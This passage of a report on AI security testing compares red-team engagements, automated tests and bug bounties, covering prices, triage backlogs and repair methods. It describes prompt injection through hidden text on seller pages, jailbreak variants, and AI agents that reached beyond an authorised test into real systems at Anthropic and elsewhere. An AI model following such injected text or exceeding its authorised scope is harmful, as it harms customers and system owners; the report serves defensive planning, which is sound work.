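The cost per flaw is much harder to carry over from browsers to AI. When a browser developer pays $3,000 for a report and fixes the bug, that bug is usually gone, whereas an AI developer may only make a jailbreak less reliable and then have to pay for another report of a reworded version. The exposure model has the same weakness, since its F depends on exposure ending on a particular day. An owner could stop counting when an attack's success rate falls below a chosen limit, but some exposure would remain.

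All these studies also use data from before capable AI tools for finding bugs became common. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis at the end of 2024 for this reason. These tools help both testers and attackers find flaws faster, so shorter exposure times don't necessarily mean less harm. The tools also produce more reports to check. In an October 2026 review on HackerOne's AWS page, one customer blamed AI-assisted testing for longer triage times.

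### Published prices for AI testing

Many sellers of AI testing give prices only on request. Others often publish only a starting price, and the services differ too much for a direct comparison. Software Secured sells penetration tests of AI applications, and ViitorCloud's *Independent AI Security Review before the Auditor Asks* offers a longer review that includes red teaming. Aona AI, also a seller, has published an estimate of typical market prices. *G Cloud 14* (2026) is one supplier's rate card for UK government buyers. HiltLock charges per run for automated testing.

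| Source | Service | Published price |
|---|---|---|
| Software Secured | AI penetration test | From $10,800 |
| ViitorCloud | Review lasting 6 to 10 weeks | From $60,000 |
| Aona AI | Market estimate for an engagement of 2 to 4 weeks | AU$15,000 to AU$80,000 |
| *G Cloud 14* | AI penetration testing | £1,600 a day |
| HiltLock | One automated run on one live system | $500 |
| HackerOne | Platform subscription for 12 months | $500,000 list price |

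Two testers working for 15 days would cost £48,000 at the day rate in the table. The same supplier charges £1,200 a day for conventional penetration testing, so its AI testing costs a third more.

HackerOne's $500,000 figure is probably not what most customers pay. The company shows the same figure on a separate listing for penetration testing and offers custom quotes. Customers pay extra if rewards to researchers exceed an agreed pool, so a programme that finds many flaws can go over budget.

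Some services sold as continuous are really periodic tests with short gaps. Protectt.ai's *AIProtectt* includes two scans of AI agents a month and charges for further attacks by type. DeepKeep sells packages with a fixed number of runs. A buyer can apply the formula for engagements to these services. If a scan runs every 15 days and has a one-in-ten chance of catching a given flaw, the mean time to find it is about 143 days, slightly longer than with the half-yearly engagements in the example.

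A weekly HiltLock run would cost $26,000 a year. Each run would need to catch only about 5% of flaws to match those half-yearly engagements, if it had a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. That is unlikely if the runs use much the same attacks. According to HiltLock's listing, the automated run covers most known attack patterns, while human checks and scheduled retests cost extra. The retailer would probably find the familiar flaws in the first week or two and learn little from later runs until something changed.

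### Costs missing from the price

Adversa AI sells a continuous testing platform. Its *Red teaming agentic AI* warns buyers not to compare fees alone, because every kind of testing also needs work from their own staff. It gives no figures, but rough estimates are possible.

One missing cost is model usage. When software attacks the retailer's chatbot, the retailer pays its supplier for the chatbot's replies. At one cent each, 10,000 conversations a night would cost $36,500 a year, more than the weekly HiltLock runs cost. Long conversations with an AI agent could cost many times more, and any grading model adds to the bill.

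Staff time spent checking submissions is easier to overlook because it is not invoiced. At Sophos, fewer than one in five submissions earned a reward. At that rate, a programme would have to check about 820 submissions to get the 156 valid reports that Walshe and Simpson consider average. At half an hour each, that is about 410 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. At the $500 a day used in the browser comparison, this work would cost roughly $26,000, bringing the total for the average bounty programme to about $110,000 a year.

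Under the exposure model, if continuous testing finds each flaw at a rate of 0.02 a day, a flaw that the bounty finds first would otherwise have stayed hidden for another 50 days on average. For that money, the 156 reports would therefore save 7,800 flaw-days, at about $14 per flaw-day. If only the 13 critical flaws matter to the owner, the cost rises to about $170 per flaw-day. That could still be cheap for a bank, but not for a retailer whose worst flaw loses it £50 a day.

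These calculations still leave out repairs, which for an AI system may mean retraining a classifier and checking that it doesn't block more honest customers than before. A bounty can also slow repairs, because it brings in more reports for the same engineers to handle. In the example with continuous testing, the bounty shortens mean exposure by 17 days, so if the extra reports lengthen the average repair by more than that, flaws will stay open longer on average than they did before the bounty began.

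## Running engagements, continuous testing and a bounty programme together

A bounty programme creates less work for engineers if they don't have to investigate flaws that a red team or an automated test has already found. When each channel has its own inbox, severity ratings and records, three people may spend a day on the same flaw, or each may assume that someone else is fixing it. A company that uses all three channels has to decide in advance which channel handles each kind of flaw, who gets paid for it, and which version of the product each group should attack.

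### Which flaws go to which channel

A flaw in an unreleased feature takes early access to find, while one that appears once in a hundred conversations takes patience or software. The retailer with the refund chatbot could divide the work like this:

| Kind of flaw | Main channel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An old attack that works again after an update | Automated tests | Someone has to repeat it many times after every change |
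| A flaw in a feature that hasn't launched | Fixed-term engagement | Bounty hunters can't reach it yet |
| An improper refund, or a leak of another customer's data, in the live chatbot | Bounty | The outcome is easy to prove, and a varied group may find unexpected routes to it |
| A weakness that testers can find only by deceiving staff or overloading the website | Hired testers with written permission | The test could do damage if anyone could try it at any time |
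| Wrong or rude answers to honest customers | Feedback button and automated tests | The retailer mainly needs to know how common the problem is |
| A flaw in the underlying model | The supplier's own programme | The retailer can't retrain the model |

Bounty rules usually forbid some things that real attackers do. Microsoft, for example, doesn't let participants in its Zero Day Quest bounty event send deceptive messages to its employees, try to knock services offline or run automated tests that generate excessive traffic. A hired team can help cover this gap because the system's owner can agree times and limits with it. OpenAI announced in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) that the security firm SpecterOps was carrying out continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems alongside the bounty.

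The boundary can move as an owner gains experience. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI kept model safety problems out of its original bounty in 2023 because they were not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to report them through a separate form. Three years later it began paying for some of them under its Safety Bug Bounty, although ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company saying it can't reward requests for general product improvements. OpenAI can reroute reports between its safety and security programmes. The retailer could go further and have a single inbox, so that its staff choose the channel for researchers.

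HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for its customers, recommends stating the scope as an outcome that must not happen, such as "The AI assistant should not access data belonging to other users". The same sentence can be a flag for a red team, the pass mark for an automated test and a line in the bounty rules.

The division of work should only decide who looks hardest for a given flaw. If a bounty hunter notices that an old attack works again, the retailer should accept the report even though its nightly tests were supposed to catch it. Some overlap between channels is worth paying for, because each misses some flaws.

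### One severity scale and one list of known issues

If the red team rates an improper refund as high severity and the bounty staff rate it as medium, engineers can't tell which repair to do first. HackerOne advises defining each severity level with concrete examples. In its sample scale, using an AI assistant to change another user's password is critical and earns $7,000, while getting it to reveal harmless details of its system prompt is low and earns $500.

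The scale should rate the harm an attack does when it works, and the record should give its success rate separately. If one attack exposes a customer's address in 5% of attempts and another produces a rude joke in 90%, a single score that combined harm and success rate could rank the joke higher.

Programmes that share a common scale can pay different rewards, but a large difference causes trouble when a finding could fit more than one programme. OpenAI's security programme offers much higher rewards than its safety programme, so a researcher who finds a prompt injection that leaks data has a strong reason to describe it as a security flaw. Staff therefore need to classify the finding by what the attack achieved, whatever the reporter calls it.

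Findings from all channels should also go into one list of known issues. For each flaw, the retailer would record the outcome, the affected versions, the measured success rate, the finder, the date, the repair status and the regression test that covers it. Hired testers can see the full list under contract. Publishing all of it would help attackers, but bounty hunters need some warning. HackerOne suggests telling them about known issues and existing safeguards. The retailer could name broad categories publicly, for example "we are already repairing flaws that let customers combine discount codes", and keep the details private.

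Even then, when the company rejects a report as already known, the researcher has to take its word for it. Microsoft has participants accept that it may already have developed something similar and waive any resulting claims, which protects it legally but doesn't prove to the researcher that the issue was already known.

A company could prove that it had already recorded a flaw by using a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a text. It would publish the hash of its entry on the day it recorded the flaw. If someone later reported the same flaw, the company could show them the entry, and they could recalculate the hash to confirm that the entry existed on that date. Each entry would need to include a long random number so that nobody could work out its contents by hashing likely wordings.

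### Who gets paid when two channels find the same flaw

In ordinary software, two reports usually describe the same flaw if one repair would stop both attacks. It is much harder to judge whether two attacks on a model share a flaw. Google planned to use its grants for jailbreak research partly to learn how to classify jailbreaks and remove duplicates. Organisers can decide how much to pay by setting a fixed reward for each forbidden outcome, such as the $250 that HackerOne suggests for getting an image generator to show blood, but they still have to specify whether a tenth method of producing the same outcome earns another $250.

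One workable rule is to treat rewordings of the attack as duplicates until the retailer announces a fix. After that, a rewording that still works often enough counts as a new finding, because it shows that the fix failed. This gives the retailer a financial reason to test its fix properly before announcing it.

Bounty hunters can't see what the internal team has found, so they may report flaws it already knows about. If a quarter of valid reports are duplicates of this kind and the retailer pays nothing for them, a £2,000 reward averages £1,500 per valid report. Paying £500 for each duplicate raises the average to £1,625.

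Pwn2Own, a contest for finding flaws in widely used software, pays for some duplicates, which it calls collisions. According to Spider's Web's *Windows i Edge dziurawe jak ser. Upokorzyli Microsoft* (2026), one contestant that year received a reduced payment of $17,750 for attacking LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, through a flaw someone else had already used in the contest. The payment was still enough to justify weeks of preparation.

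The retailer could pay more for a duplicate report the longer it has left the flaw open. A duplicate that arrives the day after the red team's report adds little, but one that arrives four months later shows that outsiders can find a flaw the retailer has neglected. Rising payments also discourage the retailer from using "already known" as an excuse to postpone the repair.

If the retailer pays for duplicates, a hired tester could commit fraud by passing a finding to a friend who then claims the bounty. The retailer should bar staff and contractors from the bounty on any system they have tested until some months after their work ends, and cap the total it pays for one flaw. Someone outside the internal test team should decide which reports are duplicates, because that team may be embarrassed by a flaw it missed.

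### Telling authorised tests from real attacks

In October 2026 a cybersecurity start-up called Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's systems while testing them under Anthropic's bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for several days without getting in, then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off Cathedral's access the same day.

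The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral broke them by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. Anthropic disconnected the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed the flaws were fixed.

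Anthropic was right to treat the activity as an attack until it knew more, because a bounty programme doesn't permit everything a participant might do. It also can't permit testing of other companies' software unless those companies agree. Microsoft reserves the right to respond to anything on its networks that it considers malicious, even during its own bounty events.

An owner can still make authorised tests easier to recognise. ITPro reports that OpenAI requires researchers to use their own test accounts as the victims of an attack. The retailer could also give each tester a separate secret code to include in requests. If the chatbot sends a customer's details to a stranger, staff can quickly find out whether the customer is real and who sent the request. The code should never switch off monitoring, because an attacker could steal it.

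These labels also keep the retailer's statistics usable. If it runs 10,000 automated test conversations a night through systems that handle 10,000 customer conversations a month, tests will make up about 97% of its logs. Without labels, anyone measuring how often customers attack the chatbot would mostly be counting the retailer's own tests.

Some tests are meant to find out whether the monitoring staff notice them, so the staff shouldn't know that a test is happening. Two managers can hold the list of testers' codes and dates, and the staff can call these managers before contacting the police or shutting down a service. The managers should be reachable at all hours during the test.

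### Testing a fixed version while the live one changes

HackerOne recommends freezing non-essential updates during a bounty, and posting a notice with the time and version number if an emergency patch is necessary. A freeze is practical for a two-week campaign, but a standing bounty has no end date, so the live product has to keep changing while people attack it.

The retailer can instead give its hired testers a frozen copy and leave the bounty running on the live version. Each time the testers confirm a finding, an employee replays the attack on the live version.

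| Works on the frozen copy? | Works on the live version? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Repair the live version now, without waiting for the final report |
| Yes | No | Find out which change stopped the attack and add it to the regression tests |
| No | Yes | Look for a flaw that someone introduced after the freeze |

The last row applies mainly to bounty reports, which staff can replay on the frozen copy to find out whether a flaw is new. Every comparison needs repeated runs on both versions.

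When an attack stops working on the live version, the cause may be a change unrelated to the repair. The retailer can check by building a third copy, identical to the frozen one except for the repair. If the attack still works there, something else stopped it on the live version, and a later update could make it work again. The testers can spend their last few days attacking this third copy, while they still remember how they found the flaw.

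All of this depends on being able to freeze the model. If the supplier offers dated versions that don't change, the retailer can use one throughout the engagement. If not, the testers should replay a few standard attacks every morning, so they can tell from a sudden change in the results that the supplier has altered something.

### One report from start to finish

The following case and its numbers are invented. The retailer's chatbot can now summarise product pages written by outside sellers and edit delivery addresses. Twenty days after the launch, a researcher reports that text hidden on a seller's page made the chatbot redirect her test order to another address in six of ten attempts.

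| Day | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The report arrives through the bounty | It includes the version and the conversation IDs |
| 1 | An employee checks the list of known issues and replays the attack on a test copy | No match on the list; the attack works in 21 of 50 runs |
| 1 | The retailer switches off address editing and searches its order records | No sign that anyone has used the attack on a real customer |
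| 3 | The retailer rates the flaw as high severity and pays the researcher | £2,000 |
| 8 | Engineers restore address editing, but customers must now confirm each change on their account page | No unconfirmed change in 300 runs |
| 8 | The attack joins the nightly regression tests, together with ordinary address changes | An alert goes to a named employee if either kind of test fails |
| 9–11 | An automated attacker tries 400 variations | None changes an address, but three transfer a customer's loyalty points |
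| 22–26 | Two hired testers attack every feature that reads text written by outsiders | Two further findings, one of which a bounty hunter had reported two days earlier |

The flaw was open to attackers for 21 days, from launch until the retailer switched the feature off. Waiting for the permanent fix would have left it open for 28 days. In 300 runs, the chatbot never changed an address without the customer's confirmation, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 1%. It proposed the attacker's address in 24 of those runs, so the hidden text can still influence it, and a customer who confirms without reading could lose a parcel.

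The loyalty points count as a new finding because the address fix did not protect them. The retailer promises in its rules to pay a researcher a quarter of the reward when a variation of their attack exposes a different flaw, so the researcher receives another £500. Without that promise, she would have had a reason to keep her report narrow and look for the variations herself, while the flaw stayed open.

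The automated attacker only changed the wording of a known attack on product pages. The hired testers looked for other places where a stranger's text could reach the chatbot, and found one in the notes that couriers attach to returned parcels. The bounty hunter reported the testers' other finding before they did, so he gets the full reward, and the testers keep their fee. The retailer then posts a dated notice on its bounty page saying that address editing is back, and for a month it pays 30% extra for flaws in that feature.

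### OpenAI's combination of bounties and internal exercises

OpenAI now pays bonuses of this kind. It had already offered one in 2025, until 30 April, for flaws in access control, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. On 2 November 2026 it made larger changes to the Security Bug Bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now reach $30,000, and exceptional findings can still earn a base of $100,000.

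Bonuses then multiply the base. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The advertised maximum implies another 1.15 for the highest of five loyalty tiers:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The same factors explain OpenAI's other example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 with all three bonuses applied. Both examples are hypothetical, not actual payments.

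The largest bonus encourages people to test new features, where OpenAI's own tests have had the least time to find flaws. Short campaigns will offer separate bonuses for the same purpose. The quality bonus pays researchers for evidence that makes a flaw quicker to confirm and fix. The loyalty bonus rewards people who already know the products, but it doesn't exclude newcomers. Someone at the top tier who would earn $51,577 for the account takeover would still earn about $44,850 without it.

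OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it hadn't yet paid for and promised to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. Researchers who expect rewards to rise therefore have less reason to hold back a report.

Internal testing continues alongside the bounty. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce flaws and test fixes, in what the company calls its Defense Factory. During an earlier security sprint, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to finding and fixing flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. Reserving engineers for this work helps keep extra bounty reports from slowing repairs.

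Cathedral will join the next sprint, working with OpenAI's teams and models to find weaknesses and check fixes. This will combine an outside team, a short exercise and a standing bounty at one company, but it isn't yet clear how well they work together. On 4 November Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) reported that the exercise was still in preparation and that OpenAI had published no results. Cathedral's staff may learn about unfixed flaws during the sprint, so OpenAI will need to decide whether they can still claim bounties.

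### Short events inside standing programmes

Google and Microsoft have both run live events alongside their bounties and published results. Google invites the participants to its events, which it calls bugSWAT. Microsoft's Zero Day Quest starts with a challenge that anyone can enter. In 2025 the challenge ran from 4 August to 4 October, and Microsoft (2025) added 50% to rewards for critical flaws and other high-impact findings. Up to 45 people could qualify for the live event at Microsoft's headquarters in spring 2026, either through the challenge or by having submitted a valuable report in the previous year.

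| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI, Tokyo, April 2025 | More than 70 | More than $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Google, cloud, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | 130 | $1.6 million | About $12,300 |
| Google, Las Vegas, August 2025 | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Google, mixed targets, Mexico City, October 2025 | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |
| Microsoft, cloud and AI, 2025 | More than 600 | More than $1.6 million | About $2,700 |
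| Microsoft, cloud and AI, 2026 | Nearly 700 | $2.3 million | About $3,300 |

Google's figures come from its review of the year. Microsoft's first result comes from its *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025), and its 2026 result from ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The averages don't show that Google's events were better, because the two companies pay different rewards and may count reports differently. Microsoft's totals include its open qualifying round. Participants in Microsoft's 2026 event found more than 80 high-impact flaws, according to Security.NL's *Microsoft keert 2,3 miljoen dollar uit tijdens Zero Day Quest*. That is roughly one for every nine reports.

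Google's four events accounted for about 17% of the more than $17 million it paid in 2025. The Tokyo event alone accounted for about 45% of the year's AI rewards, which TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts at $890,000. But some of the flaws reported at these events might have reached Google anyway. A researcher who finds a flaw in March has a reason to save it for an event in April, especially if the event pays a bonus, and the flaw stays open in the meantime. An owner could remove that reason by paying the event rate for any flaw reported in the month before the event.

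Events also let outsiders work with staff. At Microsoft's events, engineers work with the participants, and the company's AI red team offers them training. An internal team can use these sessions to tell participants which areas it has already covered, so that they spend their time on others. In March 2025 Microsoft added "flash challenges" for particular products, including Copilot.

The US Defense Department went the other way, from short events to standing programmes. Its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, lasted a few weeks in 2016. Later that year the department opened a standing, unpaid disclosure programme, but its bounties still had end dates. CDAO's *Continuous Bounty*, an announcement by the department's digital and AI office, describes the change in December 2023 to a year-long bounty that could be extended. The new bounty started with invited researchers and a few public websites,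 and the office planned to add more systems and open it to everyone.

The same contract included a "rapid response" service. If a serious new flaw became known, the contractor, Bugcrowd, could have researchers looking for it across all the department's public-facing systems in less than 72 hours. Starting from nothing would take much longer, since someone would first have to recruit people and agree the rules. An AI developer could use a standing group in the same way when someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak. The contract is a precedent for this arrangement, but it doesn't show that the arrangement works on AI, because the targets were ordinary websites and the office's announcement describes plans without giving results.

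### Keeping testers between campaigns

A rapid response depends on having people to call. Gray Swan, which tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, relaunched its public Arena on 20 October 2026. Participants compete for prizes by attacking AI systems in simulated environments. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the opening competition, which offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections against AI agents. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the competition. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November, which gave participants a reason to return.

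Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. When the Arena opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for persuading models. Attacking an agent takes much more technical skill, because the tester may have to build a web page or other material for the agent to read.

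Fredrikson didn't say how many able testers there are. The Arena's community on the chat service Discord grew to about 15,000 people and hasn't shrunk, which he attributes to Gray Swan's hard work to keep members engaged. Membership is a poor measure of activity, however, since people can stop competing without leaving. His company also sells access to testers, so it benefits if developers believe that good ones are scarce. But his explanation is plausible, so a sponsor shouldn't assume that a large community contains many people who can test its product.

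Gray Swan tries to train replacements through its new Arena, which has beginners' challenges between the main competitions and certificates that participants can show to employers. The best performers may get invitations to paid private engagements. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. A contest record also gives developers better evidence of skill than a CV does.

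Participants may use AI agents in the Arena, but a person must direct each one. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't. Other bounty programmes would be wise to adopt a similar rule after the summer's incidents in which agents left their tests and broke into real systems.

A shared community is cheaper than having each company recruit its own, and it gives testers steadier work. But the sponsors may all end up relying on the same few dozen people, with the same blind spots. The retailer can't compete with a $300,000 contest, but it could pay five good bounty hunters a small monthly fee to try each new feature in its first week, and reply to their reports within a day.

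### When internal testing removes the easy flaws

A bounty hunter's expected earnings fall quickly as a company's own testing improves. In the hypothetical product with 30 flaws, ten are easy to find, ten are harder and ten are very hard. If the retailer does no internal testing and opens a bounty paying £500 per flaw, the first hunter finds 1.11 flaws an hour on average and earns £555 an hour.

If the retailer tests for 100 hours first, it removes about 17 flaws, including almost all the easy ones. The hunter then needs about 22 hours to find one, and expected pay falls by 96% to £23 an hour. The product is much safer, but skilled hunters may go elsewhere just when the remaining flaws are mostly hard ones.

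The retailer can raise the reward to attract hunters. It should not leave easy flaws in the product for this purpose, since attackers can find them too. At £1,090 per flaw, a hunter would again earn about £50 an hour. Paying this for all 12.7 remaining flaws would cost about £7,500 more than paying £500 each. The retailer has already saved about £8,650 in rewards on the flaws it found itself, although its internal testing also cost money.

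Companies raise rewards for this reason. Google said it raised its rewards fivefold in 2024 because bugs had become harder to find, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise*. For AI systems that have already been tested extensively, HackerOne suggests raising the minimum reward from $5,000 to $10,000 for a critical flaw and from $200 to $500 for a low-severity one. In the example, doubling the reward would bring the hunter's pay to only £46 an hour, a small fraction of what the untested product offered.

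Total spending on rewards can rise while the average researcher earns less. ITPro reports that Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers in one year and more than $20 million to 562 the next. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000. This doesn't prove that finding flaws became less profitable, because the newcomers may have spent little time on it or used AI tools to work faster.

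Higher rewards still leave all the risk with the hunter, who could work for 60 hours on a well-tested product and earn nothing. For the hardest flaws, a fixed fee is often fairer and may attract better people. After each round of internal tests, the retailer could offer its best bounty hunters a paid week on the parts where its own testers found nothing, plus the usual reward for anything they find.

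## Sorting reports and fixing flaws when testing never stops

Before an engineer can fix a reported flaw, someone has to read the report and check that the flaw is real. Bounty hunters and automated attackers can double their output overnight, but the people who check reports can't. If a company tests all year round, this triage may therefore limit its security more than testing does.

### When reports arrive faster than staff can check them

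Suppose the retailer receives 100 reports a week and its staff can check 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week, however good the reports are. After ten weeks it holds 200 reports, and if staff work in order of arrival, a new report waits 200/80 = 2.5 weeks before anyone opens it. After a year the backlog is 1,040 reports and the wait is 13 weeks.

If 15% of the reports are valid, then staff confirm 12 flaws a week, and the backlog after ten weeks contains about 30 more in reports that nobody has read. Adding another source of reports would make everyone who submits one wait longer, including whoever has found the most serious flaw.

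Staff need spare capacity even when they can keep up on average, because reports arrive irregularly. In a standard queueing model, where arrivals and checking times both vary at random, the average time from arrival to decision is

1/(capacity − arrivals)

If a team can triage 80 reports a week, the average report takes a quarter of a working day to get through triage when 60 arrive each week, one and a quarter days when 76 arrive, and five days when 79 arrive, so a triage team that is always busy is probably already too small.

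Confirmed flaws then wait in a second queue to be repaired. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, describes both queues in an opinion piece, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026). Over the past year, teams on HackerOne's platform cut the time they took to fix critical flaws by about 70%, but their backlog of unresolved critical flaws still grew because discovery sped up even more. She says the main delay comes before the repair, while staff confirm a flaw, judge what it threatens and send it to the right people.

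### From false reports to too many real ones

The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data with billions of installations. In January 2026 its bounty programme received seven submissions within 16 hours. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026), some described real bugs, but none revealed a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the bounty on 1 February to remove the incentive for poorly researched reports, many written by AI.

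Other programmes had the same problem. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April.

By then curl's problem had become the number of reports. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, though false reports had almost disappeared since March. He confirmed 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI-written reports became common, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. He credits better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. The increase came after curl had stopped paying rewards, so they can't have been the main cause.

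Good reports can take longer to check than bad ones. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk from October, puts the work at hours to days for each. Stenberg's newsletter of 9 October 2026 said curl had a record 24 vulnerabilities waiting for a single release. His 24 October newsletter described a stretch of about ten new reports a day, which took up most of his week.

AI developers can also produce large numbers of valid reports. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes an automated OpenAI search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that found 2,300 candidate bugs. OpenAI's system reproduced 1,700 of them. If checking each reproduced bug took half a day, one person would need 850 working days, or nearly four years. OpenAI says it is submitting patches as well as reports, starting with the most critical bugs.

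False reports haven't disappeared everywhere. They led Google to stop accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme on 1 October. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Payment may explain part of the difference between Google and curl, since Google was still paying for such flaws and curl wasn't. But Firefox also pays, and its developers were among those from more than 25 projects who told Stenberg, in what he calls an unscientific poll, that they were seeing the same trend as curl.

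The Internet Bug Bounty, which pools companies' money to reward people for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, has also paused submissions. It had paid out over $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to discoveries and 20% to repairs, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne, which runs it, said AI-assisted research had changed the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. The pause cut off funding for other projects' rewards, and the project behind Node.js, widely used software for running web servers, announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* that it had paused its own programme.

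Google has kept Chrome's bounty open but changed what it pays for. In spring 2026 it cut some rewards and dropped bonuses for demonstrations made "almost routine" by AI, according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026). It still expected its total spending for the year to rise. In October it partly reversed course, raising the base reward for memory flaws from $500 to $2,000. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) says the new rates also cover reports submitted after 30 April that Google hadn't finished evaluating, so some researchers may have waited more than five months for a decision.

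### How developers repair an AI system

Once staff confirm a flaw in an AI system, they can repair it in several ways. The table lists four, roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Repair | Example at the retailer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Tell the chatbot to ignore instructions on sellers' pages | The model may still obey a reworded attack |
| Restrict a tool | Require an employee to approve refunds above £50 | The attack can still influence the chatbot, and honest customers wait longer |
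| Retrain a classifier | Teach it to recognise the new attack | It may miss variants or block ordinary requests |
| Retrain the model | Ask the supplier to train the weakness out | The new version may have different weaknesses |

The retailer can combine these repairs, for example by restricting a tool to limit the damage while engineers work on a slower repair.

AI developers have published very few repair times. OpenAI's one-day fix for ChatGPT Agent is an exception, but that problem was partly in conventional software. An owner who wants to use the exposure model therefore has to measure its own repair times, preferably averaging each kind of repair separately.

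Developers who host their own models can update them for every customer at once. With conventional software, customers often have to install the fix themselves, which can cause long delays. In a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 15 November. Developers who release a model for others to download can't update everyone at once, because old copies stay in use.

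AI can also write the fix. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (22 November 2026) reports that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. This shortens the wait but leaves customers to do some of the testing. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a system prompt rewritten by AI, and the retailer should run its regression tests and a set of ordinary requests before using it.

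### Fixing more than the reported example

A fix can stop the reported attack and still leave similar attacks open. If a developer trains a classifier on a single jailbreak, the classifier may learn to recognise an unusual phrase in it, so an attacker who changes the phrase gets through. Conventional software has a milder version of this problem. Whenever curl announces its fixes, researchers use AI to search for similar mistakes and for anything the fixes missed, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

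In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to block the variants too. When a developer finds a new jailbreak, a language model generates many similar ones, and the developer uses the whole set to strengthen its defences. Retraining a classifier that reads the user's input worked best of the five methods they compared. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, this method cut the success rate of attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15.

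An attack that worked 48% of the time would work less than 0.2% of the time with the first reduction and less than 3.2% with the second. Someone who tried 100 unfamiliar variants could still expect up to three successes. The method also can't start until the developer knows about the first example. In the retailer's ten-week backlog, that example would wait two and a half weeks for someone to read it.

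Later results from training the model itself are less encouraging. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on many thousands of rewritten email attacks, but one automated attacker still succeeded almost as often as before when it attacked through the calendar. In a 2026 study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, retraining AI agents on a larger collection of prompt injections made them easier to hijack in three of four tests. Help Net Security presented the study as a warning that red teams may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times.

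Peng and colleagues got their best result by retraining a separate classifier, whereas the later study retrained the agents themselves, so the two sets of results don't conflict. The later results suggest that a developer should hold back some variants from training, preferably ones written by someone else, and test the repaired system on those rather than judge the repair by the number of training examples.

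### Reducing the backlog

Requiring proof that an attack works used to discourage careless reporters because producing it took skill. Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* (2026) that producing that proof now takes "a prompt or two". In March 2026 Google began asking for stronger evidence in parts of its open-source programme, such as a reproduction in its automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Seven months later Google stopped accepting product reports, so the requirement evidently didn't reduce the load enough.

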